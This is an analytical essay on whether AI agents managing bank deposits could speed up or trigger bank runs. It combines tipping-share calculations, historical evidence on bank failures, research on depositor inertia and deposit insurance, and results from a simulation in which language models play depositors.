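Bank depositors can withdraw whenever they like, but someone who thinks about her bank once a month behaves a little like a creditor whose loan comes due once a month. An agent that checks every minute shortens the wait to a minute. She could then have less reason to withdraw early, because her own agent can get her out at any time, but more reason to fear being late, because other depositors have agents too. In a model of debt runs, He and Xiong found that shorter loans make runs more likely under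 a wide range of conditions, which suggests that the fear of being late usually outweighs the reassurance of being able to leave quickly.

However, slowing creditors down can sometimes make runs worse. In the version that He and Xiong published in 2012, if a firm's health is volatile enough, keeping it alive longer during a run or lengthening the term of its debt can have this effect, because creditors who must wait longer are exposed to bad news for longer.

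He and Xiong's model leaves out the time between a decision to withdraw and the payment. It also rules out a sudden burst of withdrawals, because its loans mature at staggered times and only a small fraction of creditors can leave at any moment. AI agents that all reacted to the same signal could produce such a burst.

### Calculating the tipping share

None of these models shows directly what share of a particular bank's deposits has to leave before it fails. That share depends on the bank's deposits D, cash C and long-term assets A, and on how much the assets fetch in a fire sale, which is a fraction p of what they would be worth if the bank kept them.

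Suppose depositors withdraw an amount w that is larger than the bank's cash. The bank pays C from cash and has to raise w − C by selling assets. At price p, it must sell assets worth (w − C) / p to do so. It can still repay the remaining depositors if the assets it has left are worth at least as much as the remaining deposits:

A − (w − C) / p ≥ D − w

The largest withdrawal that satisfies this condition is:

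w* = (C − p(D − A)) / (1 − p)

Dividing w* by D gives the tipping share. For a bank with 100 in deposits, 15 in cash, 90 in long-term assets and a fire-sale price of 0.8, w* is (15 − 0.8 × 10) / 0.2, or 35. If depositors withdraw 35, the bank pays 15 from cash and sells 25 of its long-term assets to raise the other 20. It then has 65 in assets and owes 65 to its remaining depositors. If any more money leaves, it can't repay everyone.

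There is another way to write the same formula. If E is the bank's equity, here 5, then:

w* = C + E × p / (1 − p)

A bank can pay out all its cash without a loss. After that, it loses 0.25 on each unit it raises by selling assets at a price of 0.8, so equity of 5 can absorb the losses from another 20 in withdrawals. The following table shows the effect of changing one feature of the bank at a time.

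| Change to the example bank | Tipping share (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Fire-sale price falls to 0.6 | 22.5 |
| Fire-sale price rises to 0.9 | 60 |
| Long-term assets lose 3 in value | 23 |
| Owners add 3 in equity, which the bank puts into long-term assets | 47 |

If the fire-sale price were about 0.94 or higher, the bank could repay every depositor by selling all its assets, so no run could make it insolvent. A large enough emergency loan would have the same effect.

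The formula uses one price for every sale, but in practice the price would probably fall as the bank sold more or had to sell faster. The formula also leaves out anything the bank can borrow. And a supervisor might close the bank before it reached the tipping share.

### Adding agents to the example bank

Suppose people withdraw 5 a day from the example bank. The outflow reaches 35 in seven days.

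If agents control 20 percent of deposits under standing mandates, and 90 percent of those deposits leave as soon as a trigger fires, the bank loses 18 of its 100 at once. If people still withdraw 5 a day, they take the remaining 17 in about 3.4 days. If they withdraw only 4 a day because they now control 80 of the 100, it takes a little over four days. Either way, the run is much shorter but still lasts days.

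If agents control 40 percent of a bank's deposits and withdraw 90 percent of that money at once, the bank loses 36 percent of its deposits and passes its tipping share before any person reacts.

More generally, let a be the delegated share and f the firing rate, meaning the fraction of delegated deposits that agents withdraw at once. If people withdraw r a day, the number of days until the bank reaches its tipping share is:

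T = (w* − a × f × D) / r

If the result is zero or negative, the agents' withdrawals alone are enough to make withdrawing the best choice. The table below gives the number of days for the example bank, with people withdrawing 5 a day throughout.

| Delegated share | Firing rate 30% | Firing rate 60% | Firing rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 days | 4.6 days | 3.4 days |
| 40% | 4.6 days | 2.2 days | At once |
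| 60% | 3.4 days | At once | At once |

The effect of agents depends on the delegated share of deposits multiplied by the firing rate, which is the fraction of delegated deposits that leave at once. A delegated share of 20 percent with a firing rate of 90 percent therefore has the same effect as a share of 60 percent with a rate of 30 percent. Agents can cause a run within minutes only if this product reaches the tipping share. At a firing rate of 90 percent, they would have to control about 39 percent of deposits. If the rate were only 30 percent, agents could not make the bank fail by themselves even if they controlled every account.

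The required product can be lower if the central bank is slow to lend. If it needs two days, people will withdraw 10 in the meantime, so agents only have to remove 25. A sudden outflow could also push down the fire-sale price. At a price of 0.6, the tipping share is 22.5 percent, and agents managing a quarter of deposits would reach it at once with a firing rate of 90 percent. People would probably also withdraw faster than usual after hearing that 18 percent of deposits had left in a minute.

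On the other hand, deposit insurance could keep the firing rate low even if many people used agents.

### What delegation changes in the models

Depositors who never notice trouble can't take part in a run. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) call them "sleepy" depositors in *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence. Suppose they hold 70 of the 100 deposited in the example bank. The other depositors can withdraw only 30, which is less than the tipping share, so they have no reason to fear each other's withdrawals.

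If agents begin to monitor 10 of the 70 in sleepy deposits, the amount that can leave rises to 40 and a self-fulfilling run becomes possible. The agents control only 10 percent of deposits, far too little to make the bank fail unless people also withdraw. Multiplying the delegated share by the firing rate therefore shows when agents can cause a failure alone, but it understates the effect they can have when frightened customers withdraw too.

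Agents would also change who gets paid. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, everyone has the same chance of being near the front of the queue. If only some depositors have agents, they will usually reach the front first, and the losses will fall on the rest. People without agents would have a reason to get one or to withdraw at an earlier sign of trouble, much like the creditors in He and Xiong's rat race.

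Better information about the bank can increase or reduce withdrawals. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, the share of depositors who withdraw depends on how far the bank is from the cut-off and how large the errors in their signals are. The table below applies their formula with a cut-off of 0.50, assuming that 10 percent of depositors need their money anyway and that the cut-off stays the same when signals improve.

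| State of the bank | Withdrawals with errors of up to 0.10 | Withdrawals with errors of up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.55, above the cut-off | 32.5% | 10% |
| θ = 0.45, below the cut-off | 77.5% | 100% |

With poor signals, almost a third of depositors leave the stronger bank, many of them by mistake. More precise signals prevent this run, but they also turn a large run on the weaker bank into a complete one. Better information does not save every solvent bank, because some banks below the cut-off could have repaid everyone if depositors had stayed.

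Some evidence suggests that well-informed depositors distinguish sound banks from weak ones. Correia and colleagues describe work by Iyer, Puri and Ryan on Indian depositors. When a rumour started a run, informed depositors stayed and uninformed ones withdrew, but when a bank was in serious danger of insolvency, the informed depositors ran. In the German banking crisis of 1931, most banks lost deposits, but banks that held deposits at other banks withdrew them almost exclusively from those that later failed. Agents that could read balance sheets this well would keep deposits in sound banks more often than frightened people do.

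This benefit depends on the agents making different mistakes. Goldstein and Pauzner assume that each depositor's error is independent, so one person's excessive pessimism offsets another's optimism. Agents that use the same AI model and the same news source could make the same error and withdraw all the deposits they control from a sound bank.

Agents might also have more information about each other. If it became public that popular agents withdraw when a bank's shares fall by 20 percent, every depositor could predict a large outflow at that point. The fall would then have the same effect as Diamond's newspaper story, giving even agents that assessed the bank as sound a reason to withdraw. A credible rule that agents wait for stronger evidence could have the opposite effect, because each agent would have less reason to expect the others to withdraw.

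### Were most failed banks insolvent anyway?

All of this assumes that runs can destroy solvent banks, but that seems to have been uncommon historically. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and includes 5,120 failures. Banks that failed had usually been losing money and capital for years. Simple figures from their public accounts predicted the failures well, including those that involved runs. The failures would have been much harder to predict if random panics had brought down healthy banks.

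A bank with weak accounts may still have been solvent before its run, so Correia and colleagues looked at how much receivers, the officials who wind up failed banks, recovered from the assets of national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934. Receivers recovered an average of 75 cents for each dollar the bank owed, and 72 cents where depositors had withdrawn heavily before the failure.

Winding up a bank can destroy value, so a low recovery might partly result from the failure itself. If winding up destroyed a fifth of the value, a bank that had been just solvent would have repaid 80 cents on the dollar. On that assumption, runs on solvent banks account for 22 percent of failures before federal deposit insurance, compared with 8 percent if winding up destroyed nothing. Correia and colleagues consider both assumptions extreme, so the true share is probably between 8 and 22 percent.

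For *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), Correia and colleagues used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934, most of which did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run. They also identified 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11 percent of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Verner told MIT, in *The flawed fundamentals of failing banks*, that runs are more like "the final spasm that brings down weak banks".

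This is strong evidence that agents would not regularly destroy healthy banks. They would more often change when a weak bank fails. An earlier failure could even be useful, since an insolvent bank with inattentive depositors can stay open and keep losing money. But a sudden failure also gives the authorities less time to find a buyer or arrange an orderly closure.

The reasons solvent banks survived past runs are less reassuring. According to Correia and colleagues, some brought in "truckloads of cash" to calm customers, while others borrowed from other banks or raised equity from their owners. In 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily, often while examiners checked its books. Most of these responses take hours or days. Correia and colleagues also say that runs on solvent banks rarely cause failures partly because many depositors are "sleepy", or slow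 to react. Agents could remove both the time banks have to respond and the sleepy depositors, so runs on solvent banks might cause a larger share of failures than they have historically.

The Great Depression suggests that these protections can also weaken when many banks are in trouble at once. At its height, more banks failed than one would have predicted from their earlier financial accounts, and depositors withdrew more before the failures. Even so, receivers and examiners found that the failed banks held very poor assets.

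Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) argue in a post for the New York Fed that if insolvency is the deeper problem, policy should put more emphasis on bank capital, supervision and risk management. Capital would also help against fast withdrawals. At the example bank, each additional 1 in equity raises the tipping share by four percentage points. With 3 more in equity, the bank could lose the 36 that agents withdrew at once and still repay everyone else.

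## What keeps depositors in place: inertia and deposit insurance

When a bank gets into trouble, much of the money deposited there usually stays, because some customers know they are insured and others never notice the trouble. An agent could alert customers who would otherwise miss the trouble, but it would not change their insurance. How much agents could add to a run therefore depends on how much money stays because of inattention rather than insurance.

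### How rarely people move their money

Depositor inertia is the tendency to leave money in an account when another one would pay more or be safer. Some people never compare banks, and others know of a better account but find switching too much trouble. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) measures inertia using records of account openings and closures at more than 900 banks. Only 5 to 15 percent of depositors open a new account each year. More accounts close because the customer moved or died than because the customer found a better rate.

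In the first version of the study, which covered 12 million accounts at 89 banks and credit unions, Egan and colleagues found that customers gave better rates, fees or services as their reason for leaving in only 17 percent of cases. The most common reason for closing an account was that the customer had stopped using it. New accounts were rarer among people over 65 and more common among businesses and people with large balances. Egan and colleagues estimated that about 94 percent of depositors don't consider changing banks in a given year. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, an increase of one percentage point in short-term interest rates reduces that share by only 0.4 points.

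If even a fifth of customers had agents that constantly compared banks, the share of depositors looking for a better account would rise from 6 percent to about 25 percent.

Deposit insurance makes inattention safer, but depositors were slow to react even before it existed. Depositors in American banks that failed before federal insurance lost 34 percent of their money on average, although the banks' accounts had often shown signs of trouble for years. Correia and colleagues calculated the interest that would have compensated depositors for this risk and found that hardly any bank paid that much in 1929. They suspect that depositors were inattentive or poorly informed.

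### What inertia is worth to a bank

Inertia lets a bank pay its depositors less than they could earn elsewhere. A bank's deposit franchise value is the present value of the profits it expects to make this way, after the cost of branches and staff. A bank that wants to grow can offer a high rate to attract the few people who are shopping around, but one that already has many inactive customers may earn more by paying all of them a low rate.

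Egan and colleagues estimate that banks earn an average margin of 0.68 percentage points a year on deposits, and that this would fall to 0.32 points if every depositor were always shopping around. In the latest version of their study, inertia accounts for 57 percent of the average bank's franchise value. In the first version, they estimated that banks would have lost about $1 trillion in value if inertia had disappeared in 2023, when the stock market valued all US bank equity at about $2.3 trillion.

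Egan and colleagues then asked how much likelier JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would be to default without inertia. In their model of competition between banks, they made every depositor active every year and worked out the interest rates banks would then pay. Higher deposit rates meant lower future profits. They assumed that a bank defaults if it loses more in a year than its future profits are worth, which gives a default probability of:

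P = Φ((r + c − μ − V/D) / σ)

Here r is the interest rate on deposits, c is the cost of serving depositors, μ is the average return on the bank's lending, and σ measures how much lending returns vary. D is the bank's deposits, V is the present value of its future profits, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Egan and colleagues inferred σ from the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bank defaults. They then recalculated P with the higher deposit rate and the lower future profits, keeping σ the same.

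Suppose a bank earns 1 cent a year on each dollar of deposits, its future profits are worth 9 cents per dollar, and σ is 5 cents. Its default probability is about 2 percent. If the yearly profit falls to half a cent and the value of future profits falls to 4 cents, the probability rises to 18 percent.

JPMorgan Chase's actual default probability ranged from almost zero to about 2.5 percent over the years studied, but without inertia it would have been around 10 percent. After the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023, the probability without inertia would have exceeded 20 percent at two of the three banks. In this calculation, the banks become more likely to fail because they have less profit to absorb losses in a bad year, not because depositors panic.

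The 20 percent figure is probably too high as a forecast. Swap prices include a reward for bearing risk, so they overstate how often banks default. The calculation also holds each bank's lending fixed, although a bank with alert depositors would probably have made fewer long-term loans. The 89 institutions had only about 135,000 accounts each on average, so their customers may not behave like JPMorgan's. Egan and colleagues no longer give the figure in the abstract of the latest version, and report only that inertia "significantly reduced default probabilities" during the 2023 turmoil.

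### Why losing cheap deposits can make a bank insolvent

In the year before Silicon Valley Bank failed, rising interest rates cut the value of US banks' loans and securities by about $1.7 trillion, compared with equity of $2.2 trillion. Yet bank shares held up until March 2023. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to growing profits on deposits. When market rates rise by one percentage point, banks have historically raised deposit rates by only about 0.4 points. Because this fraction, called the deposit beta, is low, deposits become more profitable as rates rise.

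If no depositors run, the deposit franchise is worth:

F = D × ((1 − β) × r − c) / (r + δ)

In this formula, β is the deposit beta, r is now the long-term market interest rate, and δ is the share of deposits that leaves in an ordinary year. With $17.5 trillion in deposits, a beta of 0.4, yearly costs of 1.2 percent and 10 percent of deposits leaving each year, the franchise is worth $1.5 trillion at an interest rate of 4 percent. At 1.5 percent, roughly the rate in 2021, it is worth minus $0.45 trillion, because low-interest deposits save a bank little when market rates are also low. The increase in franchise value between the two rates, about $1.95 trillion, is about as large as the loss on loans and securities.

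But the bank keeps this gain only if the depositors stay. Take a bank with 100 in deposits whose loans and bonds have fallen in value from 104 to 96. With the figures above, its deposit franchise is worth 8.6, so the bank is worth 4.6. If depositors withdraw half their money, the bank sells assets worth 50 at full market price. It then has 46 in assets, 50 in deposits and a franchise worth 4.3, so it is worth 0.3. It becomes insolvent once about 53 percent of deposits have been withdrawn.

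This tipping share does not depend on a fire sale. The bank sold everything at the market price and still failed, because it lost the future profits it would have earned from each customer who left. Drechsler and colleagues call this a deposit franchise run. An emergency loan at market interest rates would replace the withdrawn cash but not those profits.

Agents could cause the same damage without moving any money. If the bank had to pass on 60 percent of a rate rise instead of 40 percent to keep its customers, its franchise would be worth only 2.9. The bank would be insolvent before any customers left, although its published accounts might not show this for some time.

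Drechsler and colleagues estimated these values for 714 US banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The table shows the average bank's value as a percentage of its assets in December 2021.

| What the estimate includes | December 2021 | February 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets minus deposits | 10.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Plus the franchise on insured deposits | 8.8 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Plus the franchise on uninsured deposits | 8.9 | 13.1 | 9.9 |

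Without any deposit franchise, about a quarter of the banks would have been insolvent in February 2023. But the average bank could have lost all its uninsured depositors and still been worth 9.7 percent of its assets, because its insured deposits had become so profitable. Among large banks, only the three that failed would have been worth less than 5 percent of their assets after such a run. Silicon Valley Bank would have had negative value, and Signature and First Republic would have been worth about 2 percent of their assets.

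Drechsler and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1 percent of banks were at risk of a run, while an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues put the share at a third. Most of the gap comes from how much weight each study gives to the deposit franchise. The lower estimate depends on insured depositors staying and continuing to accept low rates, the behaviour agents would be most likely to change. In February 2023, the insured franchise was worth about 7.7 percent of the average bank's assets. If agents had halved it, the bank's value after an uninsured run would have been about 5.9 percent of assets instead of 9.7.

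Banks would adapt if depositor inertia declined gradually. A bank that pays close to market rates has little deposit franchise to lose and can protect itself by making shorter-term loans. The risk is greatest during the change, while banks still hold long-term loans and bonds that they bought on the assumption that deposits would stay cheap.

### Phones have already made deposits more mobile

Mobile banking offers a partial test of what happens when moving money becomes easier. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, compared US banks with and without mobile apps as interest rates rose. They call the outflow caused by rising rates a "walk" to distinguish it from a run. A 4.25-percentage-point increase in the Fed's interest rate, roughly the rise in 2022, reduced deposit growth by 7.2 percent at banks without an app and by 10.6 to 16.6 percent at banks with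 one, depending on how strictly Koont and colleagues defined a digital bank.

Banks that offer apps may differ in other ways, so Koont and colleagues also compared branches of the same bank in different counties. Digital banks lost more deposits in counties where more people used the internet, a pattern that did not appear at other banks. Total outflows were also larger in counties with more digital banks, even when Koont and colleagues used only the differences in digital banking that they could trace to which banks operated in each county in 2009, before mobile banking spread. This suggests that the technology changed how depositors behaved, and did not just attract customers who were already quick to move. Attracting such customers would not by itself have made the banking system as a whole less stable.

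These findings can be reconciled with those of Egan and colleagues, who found that customers with online banking opened new accounts less often. The two studies measured different things. A customer can keep an account for decades and still move most of the balance out of the bank and into a money market fund, which invests in short-term debt and usually pays more than a bank. An agent could do the same if the customer already had a second account.

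Apps had a smaller effect on the rates banks paid. Banks without an app had an average deposit beta of 0.23, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for those with one. Digital banking also makes deposits cheaper to service, so it can raise the value of the deposit franchise even as customers become more mobile. At a traditional bank, the franchise gains value as the Fed's rate rises, at any plausible level of rates. At a digital bank with servicing costs of 1.5 percent, Koont and colleagues estimate that the franchise begins to lose value once the Fed's rate passes 7 percent. If servicing costs fell to 0.5 percent, that threshold would drop to about 4.35 percent. Above the threshold, deposits would add to a bank's losses on its bonds instead of offsetting them.

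With a mobile app, the customer still has to notice a better rate and act on it. An agent with standing permission to move money would do both, so its effect could be larger. In *Tokenized deposits could affect bank liquidity, maturity transformation*, published by the Dallas Fed in August 2026, Levy and Ramaswamy consider combining AI agents with deposits recorded on a blockchain, where transfers could settle instantly. In theory, money could then switch banks without any action by its owner. They estimate that if deposits stayed at banks for a tenth less time on average, US banks could support about $580 billion less in ten-year lending or its equivalent, out of a total capacity of about $7 trillion. Banks could respond by changing their rates or borrowing more from investors, but this would probably make loans more expensive.

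Forecasts of banks' losses to agents are still modest. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, cites a McKinsey estimate that agents put at risk $65 billion of the net interest income banks earn on deposits. For comparison, Drechsler and colleagues calculated that the rate rises of 2022 and early 2023 increased US banks' yearly deposit profits by $510 billion. A loss on McKinsey's scale, spread over many banks and several years, would not by itself cause a crisis. It could matter a good deal to a bank that depended heavily on inactive customers. Egan and colleagues found that about 15 percent of banks owed more than 80 percent of their franchise value to inertia.

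### Would insured customers run anyway?

Withdrawals by depositors seeking higher interest rates can weaken a bank, but an agent that took deposit insurance into account would not pull an insured balance out in a run, however bad the news about the bank.

Insurance covered 61 percent of deposits at the average bank that Drechsler and colleagues studied. That figure includes business accounts, which are more likely to exceed the insurance limit, so the share for households is probably higher, perhaps closer to Washington Mutual's 74 percent.

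The insured share of customers is larger still, because a few people hold most of the money. *The Dynamics of Retail Deposit Balances*, by Argyle, Iverson and colleagues, examined 12 million accounts at 154 US credit unions and found that 10 percent of depositors held 70 percent of deposits. A run by household agents could therefore be large even if only a small minority of customers had uninsured money. The paper also found that depositors with large balances, unlike those with small ones, did not respond to interest rates, so agents that moved money to earn higher rates could have their greatest effect on large balances.

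*Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2026) tracks individual accounts at a troubled bank day by day. Uninsured depositors left after bad news from regulators, while deposit insurance reduced withdrawals. Temporary insurance, which the government can introduce during a crisis, had a similar effect.

But insurance did not keep everyone at Silicon Valley Bank. A newsletter from PCBB (2026), which provides services to community banks, cites an FDIC study of who had left by March 17, 2023, a week after the bank failed. Among the largest 0.5 percent of depositors, 74 percent had left, as had 23 percent of those in the bottom fifth, whose balances were presumably well below the insurance limit. The government had guaranteed every deposit by then, so these customers would not have lost money by staying. Some may not have trusted the guarantee, and others may have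 wanted a bank that was more likely to stay in business.

When a bank fails, even an insured customer may be unable to make payments for a few days and may have to set up her salary and bills elsewhere. Koont and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Haddad and colleagues in which this disruption can be enough to cause a run by fully insured depositors. If depositors expect the bank to fail, its future services are worth less to them, and leaving becomes worth the trouble.

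Agents could make such a run more likely by removing most of the trouble of moving money. In the simplified calculation from Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a customer's choice depends on how her loss from a bank failure compares with the value of staying. Suppose that, for each dollar deposited, a failure would cause an insured customer inconvenience worth only 0.1 cents, while staying saves her time and effort worth 1 cent. She will stay if the bank can survive losing 9 percent of its deposits. If an agent reduces the value of staying to 0.05 cents, she will stay only if the bank can survive losing 67 percent. Insurance makes a failure much less harmful to customers, but it may not keep their money in place if moving it takes almost no effort.

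This calculation probably overstates the danger, because an agent that can easily move a customer's money can also set up her payments again after a bank failure, which makes waiting less inconvenient too. The result depends on whether the agent treats a small inconvenience as a reason to withdraw, which is partly up to the company that designs it.

### Splitting a balance to stay insured

Because the limit applies to each bank separately, a customer with $900,000 can insure all of it by keeping $225,000 at each of four banks. Few people want to manage four accounts, but an agent could do it easily. Argyle and colleagues found that large household accounts typically become large through a single big inflow, which might be the proceeds of a house sale. An agent could divide the money among banks on the day it arrived, long before any sign of trouble.

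If many customers did this, banks would have fewer depositors with a reason to run. Drechsler and colleagues found that a similar policy, a cap on the uninsured deposits a bank may hold, prevented deposit franchise runs. They considered extra capital a better-targeted remedy, since some uninsured deposits pay close to market rates and so add little to the franchise value a bank could lose in a run.

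However, deposits that agents have split among several banks would probably move more readily than ordinary insured deposits. The customer would already have accounts at those banks, so her agent could respond to a better interest rate faster, without opening a new account. If every account is fully insured, she need not fear losing money and the banks are almost equally safe for her, so the interest rate becomes the main difference between them. Each bank would have to pay more to keep its share.

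An agent looking for the best insured rate might even send money to failing banks. At the troubled bank that Martin and colleagues studied, new insured deposits largely replaced the uninsured ones that left. The bank had raised its rates on fixed-term deposits, and the new customers had little reason to care whether it survived. Martin and colleagues found the same pattern in a large sample of other banks. An agent would find such offers quickly. The new deposits could prevent a run, but they could also let an insolvent bank stay open and leave the FDIC with a larger bill.

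US law already restricts a similar arrangement, brokered deposits, which a third party places at banks on behalf of its customers. A well-capitalized bank can accept them freely, but a weaker one needs the FDIC's permission or cannot accept them at all, and it also faces limits on the interest rates it can offer. The FDIC's 2020 definition of a deposit broker includes businesses with the authority to move a customer's money between banks, although it has several exceptions. A company whose agents held standing mandates might well meet that definition if it placed money at more than one bank.

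If deposits placed by agents counted as brokered, a bank whose capital had fallen too low would lose access to them. That would protect the FDIC from paying for a longer decline, but the bank would find it harder to replace the uninsured deposits that were leaving. If agent-placed deposits did not count as brokered, weak banks could use high rates to attract insured money from thousands of agents at once, and the agents could move it again as soon as another bank offered more.

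## Whether many agents would withdraw at the same moment

Deposit agents could make a bank fail within minutes only if they simultaneously withdrew a large share of the money they control. The size of that share depends on how similar their decisions are.

Suppose 10,000 customers of a sound bank have agents, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the bank is about to fail. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about 500 of them withdraw, and the number almost never exceeds 600. If they all make the same mistake at once, there is a 95 percent chance that none withdraw and a 5 percent chance that all 10,000 do. Each agent is equally accurate in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

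### Four sources of herding

Agents that never communicate could withdraw at the same time because they read the same news, run on the same AI model or have the same default settings. They could also react to each other's withdrawals. The table lists an experiment that would isolate each of these causes.

| Source of herding | Example | Experiment to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal | Every agent reads the same news report | Give the agents different reports and see whether their withdrawals spread out |
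| Same model | Most agents run on one company's AI model | Keep news and settings fixed, and compare a group on one model with a group on several |
| Same default settings | Customers never change the trigger their agent came with | Keep the model and news fixed, and vary the trigger |
| Reaction to withdrawals | Agents see deposits falling and follow | Hide the other withdrawals from the agents |

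In a real run, these sources would be hard to tell apart because bad news, a falling share price and withdrawals tend to happen together. Timing would give a clue, because a shared signal or default setting can empty thousands of accounts in the same minute, while a chain of reactions takes longer because some depositors have to leave before others can follow. But if agents check their bank every minute, ten rounds of reactions take only ten minutes, so a run can be very fast even when agents don't all withdraw at once.

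### Fifteen AI depositors and one bank

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. They built a simulation, FRAIL, in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, play a bank's depositors. They tested seven models from six companies.

The bank has 15 depositors and 15 units of deposits. It holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 each if the bank keeps them but only 0.85 if it sells them early. Depositors who withdraw get 1 per unit. Those who stay to the end get 1.114 if the bank survives. In each of up to 12 rounds, every depositor sees the bank's finances and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round. Each depositor then reports a probability of withdrawing, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether it withdraws. The bank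 can pay out at most a quarter of the original deposits in a round, and any further requests lapse.

The bank becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass about 8.5 units, so its tipping share is about 57 percent. It could pay everyone in full if they all stayed, but it failed in 27 of 35 games (77 percent).

A cautious depositor has some reason to leave. If the bank fails just past the tipping share, those who stayed get back about 0.84 per unit deposited. Staying therefore loses about 0.16 per unit if the bank fails, and it gains 0.114 if the bank survives. If we ignore the chance to leave in a later round, a depositor should stay only if it thinks the bank has at least a 59 percent chance of surviving.

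Fu and colleagues played five games with each model under each set of rules. The table shows how many of the five games the bank survived, first when depositors had no way to commit to staying and then with three kinds of commitment.

| Model playing the depositors | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Depositor coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
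| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total out of 35** | **8** | **19** | **25** | **26** |

Without commitments, four models lost every game and DeepSeek's model lost none. All seven had the same bank and instructions, so the choice of model matters. Five games are too few to rank the models that survived zero, one or two of them.

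DeepSeek's model may not be safer in general. Fu and colleagues ran it at a low reasoning setting because, at the standard setting, it kept reaching its word limit before answering. It also did badly in a second game, in which eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower. The borrower defaulted in all five of its games, but in only two of the five played by Claude Sonnet 5, which had lost every bank-run game.

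The first round gives some evidence about what causes the herding. Nobody has withdrawn yet and there is no bad news about the bank, so any withdrawals must come from the model's own expectations or from how Fu and colleagues described the game. They found that the bank moved towards insolvency from the opening rounds. The average reported probability of withdrawing then climbed towards 53 percent, which looks like a reaction to earlier withdrawals. But the instructions partly prompted this reaction by reminding depositors that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk".

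Because the random draw is repeated every round, even low reported probabilities can also lead to failure. A depositor that reports a 7 percent probability of withdrawing every round has a 58 percent chance of leaving within 12 rounds. If all 15 depositors did this, the bank would fail more often than not. Most reports in the failed games were probably well above 7 percent, so the repeated draw is unlikely to be the main cause of those failures. Still, a real agent would withdraw only when its trigger fired, not by a random draw each round.

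### Why early commitments helped

Fu and colleagues then let depositors commit to keeping their money in the bank, with the program enforcing each promise:

- **Paid promises:** The bank offers chosen depositors a bonus for staying, payable only if it survives. A depositor that accepts cannot leave before the agreed date.
- **Unpaid agreement:** The bank asks depositors to stay without paying them. Those who sign can leave after one round's notice.
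- **Depositor coalition:** Depositors form a group by themselves. Members see each other's balances and can vote to announce the group's total to outsiders. Leaving takes three rounds, and nobody can rejoin.

Coalitions worked best, cutting failures from 77 to 26 percent. Bonuses helped least because each one added to what the bank owed and the bank offered them sparingly. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units with bonuses, 10.2 under the unpaid agreement and 11.9 in coalitions.

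Part of the benefit comes from reducing the amount that can be withdrawn. The bank fails only if about 8.5 of the 15 units leave, so once 6.5 are locked in, the remaining depositors cannot withdraw enough to make it fail, at least while the promises hold and the bank owes no bonuses. Depositors in the coalition games committed 6.35 units in the first round alone, which is almost enough.

This helps explain why early promises mattered. Fu and colleagues compared games by the share of funds that depositors had committed within three rounds. Games ended well 82 percent of the time when that share exceeded 45 percent, and 37 percent of the time when it was 10 percent or less. The low-share group includes all the games without commitments, which exaggerates the contrast. In the bank-run games that allowed commitments, the survival rate was 58 percent in the group with the fewest early promises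 and 91 percent in the group with the most.

Commitments also seem to have made the other depositors less inclined to withdraw. In the coalition games, depositors outside the group reported about a 20 percent probability of withdrawing, whereas without commitments the figure approached 53 percent. One Claude Sonnet 5 depositor reported only 5 percent, citing the 5.6 units already committed. However, depositors learned of new commitments immediately but of withdrawals only a round later, which may explain some of the effect.

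The two GPT models barely benefited from the coalition. Fu and colleagues suggest that results depended on how much each model used the option it had. A safeguard that relies on agents choosing to use it could therefore fail with the models that need it most.

A larger difficulty with applying this to real accounts is that an agent cannot be sure the bank is sound. FRAIL's bank is always sound at the start, so promising to stay is always good for depositors as a group. If an agent had locked up a customer's uninsured money at Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of March 9, 2023, only the government's later guarantee would have removed her risk of a loss.

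### How far the 77 percent figure applies

Fu and colleagues chose numbers to make the outcome sensitive to what depositors did. To test whether a stronger bank would survive, they ran the game with four of the models and gave the bank more cash and better assets. Under the game's rules, this bank could lose about 77 percent of its deposits before becoming insolvent, but it still failed in 17 of 20 games.

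A more serious limitation is that FRAIL has no deposit insurance or central bank, and its depositors do not need their accounts to receive a salary or pay rent. The results are therefore more relevant to a small firm with a large uninsured payroll account than to most households.

Every game also used a single model for all the depositors. This reasonably represents a market with one dominant agent, but it cannot show whether a few steady depositors would calm the rest or withdraw with them. Testing groups of different models would be an easy next step. The 77 percent figure shows that capable models can cause a sound bank to fail while each tries to protect its own money, but it is not an estimate of how often agents would do so in practice.

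### Language models in place of human depositors

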